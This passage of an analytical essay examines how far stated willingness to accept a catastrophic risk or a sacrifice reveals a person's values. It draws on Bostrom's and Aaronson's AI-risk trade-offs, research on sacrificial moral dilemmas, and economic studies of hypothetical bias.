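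Baron and Leshner acknowledge that a person who gives up an absolute prohibition under questioning may still care about the value enormously and demand a huge benefit before sacrificing any of it. They also deny that their results predict behaviour, or that people who violate a value in practice must be insincere about it.

### What a refusal can hide

A refusal is therefore about as hard to interpret as a concession. The speaker may have a real side constraint, may not have thought of the case that would change her mind, or may believe that the choice never comes up. When Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and cutting one of two programmes, participants said such choices "can always be avoided" in 23% of cases where they had declared both programmes protected, against 12% otherwise. Anscombe's reply about the hydrogen bomb is similar. It can be a good reply, but it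 doesn't establish what the speaker would do if she could not avoid the choice.

People who refuse to compare lives with other goods still make such comparisons implicitly. Baron and Leshner mention that someone who crosses a road to collect a large cheque accepts a small risk of death for money, and that governments do not spend enough on health to vaccinate every child. A health minister may sincerely say that no sum is too great for a child's life, but her budget will still limit what is spent on saving one.

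Some people have general policies about hypothetical questions. Yudkowsky seems to feel obliged to answer them, so his willingness to answer the question about deaths partly reflects that policy. A politician whose advisers have told her never to answer hypotheticals will refuse the same question, and her refusal is equally weak evidence of how she values the lives involved.

Baron and Leshner suggest that a listener who wants to know more can ask about small harms and low probabilities, where people are more willing to make trade-offs, and extrapolate from the answers. Someone who will not say how many deaths she would accept to prevent a catastrophe might say whether she would accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a war. Baron and Leshner leave open whether she would recognise the extrapolated figure as her own.

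## Separating beliefs from values when someone accepts a risk of catastrophe

People who hold these three views disagree about whether a listener can separate a speaker's beliefs from her values, whether answers to moral dilemmas track the speaker's other values, whether people do what they say they would do in an imagined case, and whether listeners read too much into such answers. Beliefs and values are especially hard to separate when someone accepts a risk of catastrophe, because her answer depends on both what she expects to gain and how much she wants it. But some people have put a number on the risk, and simple arithmetic shows how much a listener can infer from that number.

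### How large a risk is worth taking

Suppose a patient can live with an illness or have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Let S be the value to her of living with the illness (the status quo), G the value of being cured, and B the value of dying on the operating table. If the operation kills her with probability p, its average value to her is (1 − p)G + pB. That is at least as good as S when

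p ≤ (G − S)/(G − B).

The right-hand side is her break-even risk, the highest chance of death at which the operation is still worth having. If she assigns death a value of zero, the break-even risk simplifies to 1 − S/G. A patient who thinks a cure would be twice as good as living with the illness should then accept a risk of up to 50%.

If she names her break-even risk, a listener can calculate how much she values the improvement she hopes for (G − S) relative to what she would lose by dying (S − B). The improvement is worth a ninth of the loss if her break-even risk is 10%, and nine times the loss if it is 90%. If she says only that she would accept a 10% risk, the listener learns that the improvement is worth at least a ninth of the loss, and possibly far more. Most concessions give only a minimum like this, because people rarely say at what risk they would start to refuse.

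Even with an exact ratio, the listener can't tell why the patient wants the operation. She may expect only a few more years and value each one highly, or expect many and care less about each. Both G and S combine her expectations with her values, and S depends on how fast she thinks the illness will progress. To separate her expectations from her values, the listener has to ask her what she expects or stipulate it.

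The formula also assumes that she judges gambles by their expected value. Someone who accepts a side constraint, or who is especially averse to losing everything, may refuse a gamble that passes the test.

### Bostrom's 97%

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to everyone alive. Critics have compared building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky heart surgery, because without superintelligence 170,000 people will go on dying each day. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those who already exist.

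In his simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence at once or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With S = 40, G = 1,400 and B = 0, the formula gives 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Launching raises average remaining life expectancy if the risk of failure is below that level.

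The 97% figure is high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 80 years, the break-even risk for someone with the same values would be 1 − 40/80, or 50%. Bostrom works out the case of 60 years, which gives 33%. He also allows for life after superintelligence to be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the 60-year figure would rise to 67%, and if it were ten times as good, to 93%. Someone who expected 60 years but thought them about 23 times as good as present ones would arrive at 97%, the same figure as someone who expected 1,400 years no better than present ones.

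Changing only the values can move the break-even risk just as far. Some people care less about a year the further off it is, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate. At his medium rate of 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and the 1,400 years are worth about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

Bostrom also says that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, even if winning came with $10,000. Without the money, this is the 80-year case, in which people should be indifferent under the formula. Their reluctance suggests that an extra year matters less to people the more years they already have. He takes a typical figure for this effect from health economics, which in the simple model would lower the break-even risk from 50% to about 40% for the coin toss, and from 97% to about 93% for the 1,400 years.

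A reader on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected that a failed launch could be much worse than death, for example if powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Such an outcome would make B negative. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk would be 1,360/2,800, or about 49%.

Other readers complained that the model leaves out future generations. Suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence, and someone values its descendants at 100,000 life-years for each person now alive. That adds 100,000 to both S and G but leaves B at zero, because an extinct species has no descendants. Her break-even risk is then 1,360/101,400, or about 1.3%.

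| Change to the simple model | Break-even risk | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Nothing |
| Success brings 80 years | 50% | Expectations |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | Values |
| Failure as bad as 1,400 good years are good | 49% | Expectations, values or both |
| Descendants count for 100,000 years per living person | 1.3% | Mostly values |

A listener cannot tell from someone's willingness to accept a roughly 50% risk of catastrophe whether that person doubts what medicine can achieve, cares little about years far in the future, or fears something worse than death.

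The risk someone accepts also depends on the alternatives. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to wait 9.4 years, when the risk will be 19%. Someone who would accept a 97% risk if the choice were now or never would wait for the risk to fall to 19% if she could, without changing her values or her view of what success would bring. Bigman and Gray found a similar shift when they added equal treatment as a third option in the Moral Machine.

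The model also helps locate Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who he says regard doom as almost certain. If the risk were 99% and research could not reduce it, never launching would be best even under Bostrom's simple model. If research reduced the risk by 1% a year, the best choice under the model would be to wait about 36 years, slightly longer than the 30 years Yudkowsky suggested in TIME. Up to that point, the three could share all the values in the model and disagree only about the facts. A difference in values would show only when the wait ended, because the risk would still be 69% and someone who cares as much as Yudkowsky does about humanity's distant future would presumably refuse to launch.

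### What Bostrom says he endorses

Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note above the paper on LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect which timeline was best overall. He had planned a second analysis from an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

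Bostrom was more explicit when he answered readers. One had taken the simple model to mean that a 97% risk of doom was acceptable if life expectancy rose to 1,400 years. He replied that saying so would risk being "highly misleading", because the model shows only that launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk. He told another reader that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, so it was worth examining by itself.

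These replies are fair, but the word came from Bostrom. His tables of break-even risks are headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting". The abstract also mentions the person-affecting stance, so people who found the paper through Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), which reprinted the abstract, could see that condition.

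Bostrom's earlier work is also evidence that the 97% does not summarize his values. He cites a 2003 paper of his as showing that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays in developing technology could be best if they reduced existential risk. Both analyses can be correct, but nobody can fully hold both sets of priorities, so in at least one of them he was working out a view he did not fully share. He did much the same in the sentence about standard utilitarians that Torres quoted without its opening words.

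### Objections to the chosen stance

Bostrom's paper dismayed Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He predicts that if critics accuse Bostrom of recklessness, Bostrom can say that he was only calculating where the person-affecting view leads. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and postponing the one that counts future generations, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the second analysis is published.

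A LessWrong reader also expected people to use the paper this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He added that the same was true of much of his other writing, and that he had no comparative advantage in staying "on message".

Häggström mainly objects to Bostrom's conduct. That objection could be fair even if Bostrom doesn't believe that only existing people matter, because a paper can encourage a dangerous race whatever its author thinks. Passages where he relies on the person-affecting stance without flagging it would be better evidence of his own view, and a second LessWrong reader thought the paper had many. For instance, Bostrom writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, though on LessWrong he wrote "plausible".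 He also sums up the practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing before full deployment. In his conclusion, he says that the analysis does not imply any policy and offers the slogan only to readers who want one, but in the abstract he omits that disclaimer and presents the slogan as the best strategy under many of the model's settings.

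The same reader compared the person-affecting stance to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone in his way, and argued that it settles the answer before any modelling. The reader reasoned that if humanity should gamble any amount on immortality for the living, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble on AI. Bostrom asked how he could have stated the assumption more prominently than in his subtitle, which ends "for Existing People". The reader answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, and that almost any elected politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they otherwise lived happily until they died. This example is a good test of whether people value anything beyond the living, because in it the living lose nothing else.

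Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for the current population than on preventing distant harms, so they act more like they are benefiting existing citizens than treating all possible future people equally. But the reader had claimed only that people are not indifferent to extinction, not that they care equally about future generations. On the figures in the table, even someone who gave distant descendants much less weight than living people could refuse nearly all of the risk. A third reader objected to the comparison with a sociopath, saying that some people hold person-affecting views because they think altruism means helping those who exist rather than creating more happy people.

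Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could instead stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years each for the rest. The reader who noticed this thought almost everyone would find the second deal abhorrent. But the gamble is worse in one respect, because under the second deal the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people at random might differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the results were parallel. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

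Bostrom's first answer relies on something like a side constraint, which his formula leaves out. This suggests he does not think acting is permissible just because the risk is below break-even. But the answer works only if launching a machine that will probably kill everyone is more like letting progress continue than like killing, and many people would dispute that.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. If ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he guesses that they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom told a LessWrong reader that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery,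 and that analysing the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever ought to make it. That is true, but a patient can refuse surgery, while nobody can opt out of a launch that may kill everyone.

Bostrom argues in the paper that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch of AGI than people who are young and comfortable, but he warns that people's stated preferences may not follow this pattern. People disagree about how risky AGI is and how good life after it would be. An old person may want a delay for the sake of a grandchild, and people may adjust their answers to what is socially acceptable. So even a worldwide vote on the acceptable risk would not directly show what each voter values.

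### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, written while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He named a much smaller risk, confessing that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02". He would not want the answers if everyone were certain to die immediately afterwards.

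If 2% is his break-even risk and catastrophe counts as zero, then 0.02 = 1 − S/G, so G = S/0.98. A world with the answers (G) is worth about 2% more to him than a world without them (S), so the answers are worth a forty-ninth of what the catastrophe would destroy. That sounds modest, but the same 2% risk of killing all eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average, and many people would be shocked to see someone accept that to satisfy curiosity.

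The number also doesn't show what he expects from the answers. He says that curiosity and wonder are central to why he wants language models to exist, and his examples include the quantum theory of gravity and the mystery of consciousness. But he does not say whether he accepts the 2% risk partly for the useful things people might do with such knowledge.

Some readers took the 2% as his estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), replied that he had never said so. The readers had confused a limit on acceptable risk with a forecast, though under contextualizing norms it was natural to assume that someone defending GPT thought the danger was within his limit. He then gave a forecast, which also happened to be around 2%, of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human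 extinction. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

One commenter on the first post distinguished Aaronson's limit from his forecast, and called him inconsistent on the grounds that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%. Comparing the two numbers is the right test, but the 30% was the commenter's forecast. Aaronson would be inconsistent only if his own forecast exceeded his limit. Even then, he could say that he set the limit for a risk taken in exchange for the answers alone, and that he would risk more for an AI that also cured diseases or prevented wars.

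Other dangers complicate the inference. Aaronson wrote that even before AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of threats such as nuclear war and climate change. Suppose someone puts that chance at 10% and believes that AI would remove it. She should then accept up to a 10% risk from AI even if she had no interest in humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson's definition mentions only the answers to those questions, so it seems to exclude this benefit, but anyone who hears only the figure could mistake a fear of nuclear war for a desire to know the answers.

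### Taking the same risk repeatedly

A small risk can become large when repeated. If humanity has a 98% chance of surviving each of 35 independent gambles, it has a 49.3% chance of surviving them all (0.98³⁵). If each success also makes the world better by the break-even factor that Aaronson's number implies, 1/0.98, then 35 successes make it about twice as good. Someone who takes all 35 gambles therefore faces roughly the coin toss that Bostrom thinks few people would accept.

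Aaronson would not necessarily accept the coin toss, because he named his limit for a single prize, and humanity can learn all the answers only once. The arithmetic is more of a problem for anyone who would use 2% as a standing limit for approving new technologies.

Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to another part of *Should GPT exist?*, in which Aaronson argued that activists who felt certain they were saving the world from nuclear power had increased reliance on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power but thought AI was different, because a mistake with it could mean losing everything.

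Alexander asks readers to imagine starting with $1,000 and betting once a day, double or nothing, on a coin toss they can call correctly 75% of the time. Betting everything each day gives the highest average result, about $7,600 after five days, but also a 76% chance of losing everything. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, they would stake half their money each time. Alexander notes that the idea briefly became famous when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, failed at it. He concludes more generally that even someone with a very good bet should not stake everything on it.

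Most technologies put much less than everything at risk. Society has mostly recovered from thalidomide and leaded petrol, and Alexander thinks ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, would probably leave a handful of people dead in accidents and everyone else safe and prosperous. Ten technologies like AI with the same odds would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of bringing unimaginable abundance, and would otherwise kill everyone. His conclusion depends heavily on the even odds. If each technology had a 2% chance of catastrophe, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving all ten, but still nearly a one-in-five chance of losing everything.

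Kelly's rule, if applied strictly, would forbid far more than Alexander wants to. It amounts to maximising the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm approaches minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. B would then be infinitely bad, and the break-even risk would be zero no matter how large the possible gain. Alexander accepts that every technology has some minute chance of destroying the world, and he would find it depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI before something else killed us. He also says that a careful reading shows he and Aaronson do not disagree. He does not name a limit of his own, so it is unclear whether he would accept Aaronson's 2%.

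Kelly's advice suits a gambler who can keep playing as long as she never stakes everything. It suits Bostrom's heart patient less well, because she will die soon even if she takes no risks. Individual people are like the patient, since they will all die within decades without some medical breakthrough, but humanity as a whole may be like the gambler. Choosing between the two comparisons requires a value judgement about whether the survival of the species matters beyond the lives of its present members, and a forecast of how long humanity would last without superintelligence.

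## Whether answers to moral dilemmas track a person's other values

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people will agree to kill one person to save several, which is a simpler concession than accepting the risks that Bostrom and Aaronson considered. In the footbridge case, a runaway train is about to kill five workmen, and you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Researchers call such cases sacrificial dilemmas, and the doctor with ten dying patients and Williams's botanist both face one.

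Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian would push the stranger, so the psychologist Joshua Greene and many others after him called people who agreed to push "utilitarian". Greene argued that people refuse because they recoil from violence, and accept because they stop to weigh harms and benefits. His account fitted evidence that people with more working memory, and people who deliberate more, accept sacrifices more often. Some researchers went further and treated refusals as errors of judgement, although as many as 90% of people refuse to push the stranger. If Greene's account is right, someone who accepts a sacrifice probably cares more than most people about saving the greater number.

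### The link with antisocial traits

But someone who hardly minds killing will also push the stranger. Bartels and Pizarro (2011) tested this in *The mismeasure of morals* by giving 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. One questionnaire measured psychopathic traits by asking students how much they agreed with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to others, with statements such as one recommending flattery as the way to manage people. A third measured how meaningless they found life.

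Students were more willing to sacrifice someone if they scored higher on psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.38), Machiavellianism (0.35) or finding life meaningless (0.21). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The first two correlations hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for gender and the wish to make a good impression. Still, psychopathic traits account for only about 14% of the variation in students' answers.

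The choice of dilemmas may have strengthened the link. In nine of the 14, the person deciding would also die unless someone was sacrificed. For example, a submarine captain who lacks enough oxygen for his crew can save himself and the others by shooting an injured man. The correlation with psychopathic traits averages 0.27 across these nine dilemmas and 0.15 across the other five. A callous person may accept the sacrifice to save her own life. However, three of the other five require only flipping a switch, which may also explain the difference.

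Bartels and Pizarro pointed out that a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge gives the same answer as a person who reluctantly concludes that five deaths are worse than one. Nobody would say that the man who likes the idea was persuaded by utilitarianism. Bartels and Pizarro did not conclude that utilitarianism is false or that utilitarians are psychopaths.

### Sacrificing one person and caring about strangers

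If people accept sacrifices because they care impartially about everyone, they should also be unusually generous to strangers and less inclined to favour themselves, their families and their countries. Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested this in four studies of American adults recruited online (*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, 2015).

The first study, with 194 participants, again found that people who accepted sacrifices had more psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.29). They were also more tolerant of misconduct at work, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year (0.25). These links appeared even though the study asked what people *should* do morally. In the study of 102 students described earlier, psychopathic traits predicted answers only when the question was what they *would* do, so that difference in wording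 does not always matter.

In the second study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who accepted more sacrifices in the study's eight dilemmas said they would give slightly less (−0.12) and were a little more likely to agree that acting against your own interest is irrational (0.16). The link with smaller donations came mainly from the four dilemmas in which killing someone would also save the participant's own life (−0.18). Accepting the sacrifice in the other four had almost no relationship with donations (−0.04).

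The other two studies asked directly about moral views that utilitarians tend to hold. In the third, 190 participants judged, among other things, whether people in rich countries should help the poor abroad and give things up for future generations. In the fourth, 232 participants considered dilemmas such as whether to save your mother or a peace negotiator. In both studies, the correlation between these judgements and accepting sacrifices was within 0.04 of zero. Samples of this size could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1, but they should have detected a strong one.

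The fourth study also offered participants a real bonus of up to $1, which they could keep or give to charity. Neither their answers to the sacrificial dilemmas nor their answers to the dilemmas about helping strangers predicted how much they gave. Because both sets failed, and 41% of participants gave nothing, this result is weak evidence about sacrificial dilemmas in particular.

Kahane and colleagues suggest that most people who accept a sacrifice are following the ordinary thought that it is better to save more lives, all else being equal. People can think this without treating a stranger's interests as equal to their own. They compare accepting a sacrifice to rejecting a religious rule against eating pork. Someone who rejects that rule is not necessarily an atheist, since she may be a devout Christian.

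### Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

Utilitarianism requires two things that most people resist: harming an innocent person when this does the most good, and giving up a great deal for strangers. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, call these instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. They illustrate the difference with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. A club inspired by his arguments for giving to charity organised an event where he was due to speak, but disability activists stopped him because he defends killing some severely disabled babies.

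The researchers built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure the two attitudes separately. Five of its statements concern impartial beneficence, such as that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. Four concern instrumental harm, such as that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The two sets of answers had almost no relationship among the 960 people whose responses the researchers used to develop the scale (0.04), and only a weak one among 282 others (0.14). In the second group, they also had very different relationships with other traits and judgements:

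| Measure | Correlation with impartial beneficence | Correlation with instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Hypothetical donation to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Approval of helping strangers over oneself or one's country | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Approval of sacrifices in dilemmas | 0.21 | 0.32 |

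The last row complicates the earlier finding that accepting a sacrifice is unrelated to impartial concern. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence approved of sacrifices somewhat more often, and the difference between 0.21 and 0.32 was not statistically significant. The researchers found this puzzling and suggested that the change in dilemmas might matter, since the new ones were about whether someone else should push the man and the old ones were about the participant.

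The researchers also divided the 282 people into high and low scorers on each attitude. Of the 97 who scored high on instrumental harm, 50 also scored high on impartial beneficence, compared with 67 of the other 185. So people who approved of harm for a good end were somewhat more likely than the rest to approve of making great sacrifices to help strangers, but only about half of them did.

The result was very different among 81 people who worked on or studied moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. Their two sets of answers correlated at 0.75, presumably because many had adopted a theory that required both attitudes or rejected both. The researchers recruited them partly through the mailing lists of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. Willingness to sacrifice one person for many is therefore better evidence of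 impartial concern in someone with an explicit ethical theory than in an ordinary member of the public. A critic who cites the link with psychopathic traits against a philosopher's thought experiment is relying on results from a different population.

Even so, Everett and Kahane (2020) argue in *Switching tracks?* that the dilemmas test only one of the points where utilitarianism conflicts with common sense.

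### Estimating concern and aversion separately

Someone may accept a sacrifice in a moral dilemma out of strong concern for the many or weak aversion to harming the one, and counting the sacrifices they accept cannot distinguish these motives. In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski estimated each motive separately using process dissociation, a technique borrowed from memory research.

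The technique requires two versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma that Bartels and Pizarro used, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and you can prevent this by smothering the baby. A matching version might have the soldiers only steal the villagers' valuables. Concern for the best outcome favours smothering the baby in the first version but not in the second, whereas aversion to harm favours refusing in both. Conway and Gawronski call the first kind incongruent, because the two tendencies conflict, and the second kind congruent.

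They then assume that a person follows the best outcome with probability U. If she does not, she refuses to do harm with probability D, because the act repels her. If neither tendency decides the matter, she accepts the harm. Her refusal rates should therefore be

incongruent dilemmas: (1 − U)D

congruent dilemmas: U + (1 − U)D.

Subtracting the first rate from the second gives U. Dividing the first rate by (1 − U) then gives D.

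Suppose Ann and Ben each answer many dilemmas of both kinds, with these invented results:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses when harm does the most good | 40% | 40% |
| Refuses when harm does not do the most good | 90% | 50% |
| Concern for the outcome (U) | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Aversion to harm (D) | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 |

Ann and Ben both accept 60% of the sacrifices that save more people, so they would look the same in an ordinary dilemma study. But Ann finds harm much more repellent than Ben does, and accepts it because she cares about the result. Ben also accepts half of the sacrifices that do more harm than good.

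The estimates depend on the model's assumptions. Someone who refuses in every dilemma gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, even if she refuses only because she dislikes intervening in anything. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gets a D of about 0.5 without having thought about harm.

Conway and Gawronski found that people with more empathic concern had a stronger aversion to harm, but not a stronger concern for the outcome. A distracting mental task weakened people's concern for the outcome but not their aversion to harm. This is some evidence that the scores for aversion to harm and concern for the outcome measure different things.

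### The reply to Kahane and colleagues

In 2018 Conway, Greene and two colleagues used the technique to test the claim that accepting a sacrifice does not reflect concern for the greater good. Over seven studies, they reproduced many of the Kahane group's results when they scored acceptance in the usual way. When they estimated the two tendencies separately, they found that people with more antisocial traits had less aversion to harm, but not more concern for the outcome. Concern for the outcome was associated with moral concern about minimising harm. They also found that philosophers who called themselves utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to accept sacrifices.

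Their results suggest why the earlier correlations could be near zero even if some people accept sacrifices out of kindness. A kind person may care more about the five and also find it harder to kill the one. The first makes her more likely to accept the sacrifice and the second less likely, so her kindness may have no visible effect on how many sacrifices she accepts.

Kahane and colleagues had tried to deal with this by adjusting for psychopathic traits, and still found no link between accepting sacrifices and impartial concern. But a psychopathy questionnaire is only a rough measure of aversion to harm. Two people with no psychopathic traits may differ greatly in how reluctant they would be to push a stranger off a bridge, and the adjustment would not account for that difference.

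The two groups also use "utilitarian" differently. Conway's group applies it to any judgement that favours the greater good, whatever the person's reasons. Kahane and colleagues object that someone who gives weight to saving five lives may only be recognising a duty to help, which most opponents of utilitarianism also accept. A true utilitarian would think that only the effect on everyone's well-being counts. On this point, both groups can be right about the same person, since she may accept the sacrifice because she cares about the five workmen and still see no reason to give a kidney to a stranger.

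### What a single answer leaves open

Someone may accept a sacrifice that saves more people because they have more concern for the many or because they are less averse to harming the few. Knowing only how often they accept such sacrifices doesn't let a listener tell which, because it gives him one equation with two unknowns. Ann's and Ben's values of U and D both satisfy it, as do many others. A single answer doesn't even establish how often the speaker accepts, so in either case the listener needs other evidence.

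Yudkowsky's concession is better evidence of his values than most concessions are, because he would give up humanity for kind, happy successors but not for an unfeeling machine. This contrast resembles the one between incongruent and congruent dilemmas, and it suggests he accepted the trade because of what it would achieve. Someone merely indifferent to killing would have no reason to care which successors humanity got.

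However, the contrast does not show how much the killing itself would trouble him. In the model, someone who always chooses the best outcome has a U of 1, so the formula for D becomes 0/0, which is undefined. To learn how much the killing matters to him, a listener would have to keep the results the same and change the action needed to produce them. The ventilator survey did this by comparing giving a patient an available ventilator with taking one away from somebody else.

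## Whether hypothetical choices match real ones

Even a carefully varied set of dilemmas shows only what people say they would do. Economists have compared hypothetical choices with real ones for longer than moral psychologists have, because they can measure both how much someone says they would pay and how much they actually pay.

### What people say they would pay

Governments and companies often want to know the value of something that has no price. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) traces the modern interest in such questions to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which lawyers had to work out what it was worth to soak up the oil and protect wildlife in Alaska. Researchers can ask people the most they would pay, or whether they would pay a particular price. They can also ask people to choose repeatedly between products with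 different features and prices, and infer from the choices what each feature is worth to them.

Researchers have to sell people something to find out what they will really pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe a lottery in which the participant names the most she would pay and the researcher then draws a price at random. If her figure is at least as high as the price, she must buy at that price. Otherwise she cannot buy. She gains nothing by misstating her figure, because it never sets the price. If she understates it, she may miss a purchase at a price she would have accepted, and if she overstates it, she may have to pay more than she wanted to.

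Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually pay or do when the choice is real. Economists usually express it as a ratio, the average hypothetical payment divided by the average real one. If people say they would pay $15 for a lamp but actually pay $10, the ratio is 1.5.

List and Gallet (2001) analyzed 29 experimental studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, thought this figure exaggerated the problem. Some earlier researchers had measured hypothetical payments with one method and real payments with another, so part of the gap could have come from the difference in method.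 Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that used the same method for both, which gave them 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The average ratio of hypothetical to real payments was still 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. A few very large overstatements, the largest by a factor of 25, had pulled up the average.

Later researchers with more data have found much the same pattern. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies, and Crane reports that participants said they would spend about twice what they really spent. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, drew 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found that hypothetical amounts averaged 2.11 times the real ones, with a median of 1.41 times. For consumer goods alone, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of only 21%. Even the real payments come mostly from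 experiments, where participants may know they are being watched, and Hu told Crane that he takes those figures "with a grain of salt".

The gap between hypothetical and real choices tends to grow with the amount at stake. Murphy and colleagues estimated from their data that people barely overstate when they say they would pay $10, but that the stated amount is 1.5 times the real one at $21.50 and twice the real one at $32.50. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more overstatement for expensive products, as they had expected, because a person's budget limits what she can spend but not what she can say she would spend. These figures cannot be extrapolated from purchases to choices about lives, but if people already misjudge themselves at $30, there is little reason to trust their predictions about whether they would sacrifice a city.

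Hypothetical answers can be informative even when they differ greatly from real choices. If everyone stated twice what they would really pay for a lamp, a researcher would get every amount wrong but still learn who wanted it most. Murphy and colleagues cite a 1996 comparison by Richard Carson and others, which found a correlation of 0.89 between survey values and values inferred from market behaviour, although the market estimates were themselves rough. So surveys can be fairly good at showing which of two things people value more, but poor at showing how much they would give up for either. The same may be true of concessions in hypothetical scenarios. If so, a listener should trust a doctor's ranking of two patients more than her account of how far she would go to save one.

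### Answers that might affect a decision

Economists have tried several ways of making hypothetical answers more accurate. Some warn people before the survey that respondents tend to exaggerate, a technique known as cheap talk. Others ask people afterwards how certain they are of their answers, or emphasise beforehand that those answers matter. Crane reports that Penn and Hu found that the warning reduced the gap between hypothetical and real choices by 41%, asking about certainty by 99%, and emphasising the importance of answers by 95%.

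The evidence that the warning works is weaker than this suggests. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, reviewed 172 articles that published their warnings. Only twelve had tested whether the warning worked, and only three of those found it clearly effective. Even a successful test may be weak evidence, because researchers tend to count anything that lowers the amount people say they would pay as an improvement.

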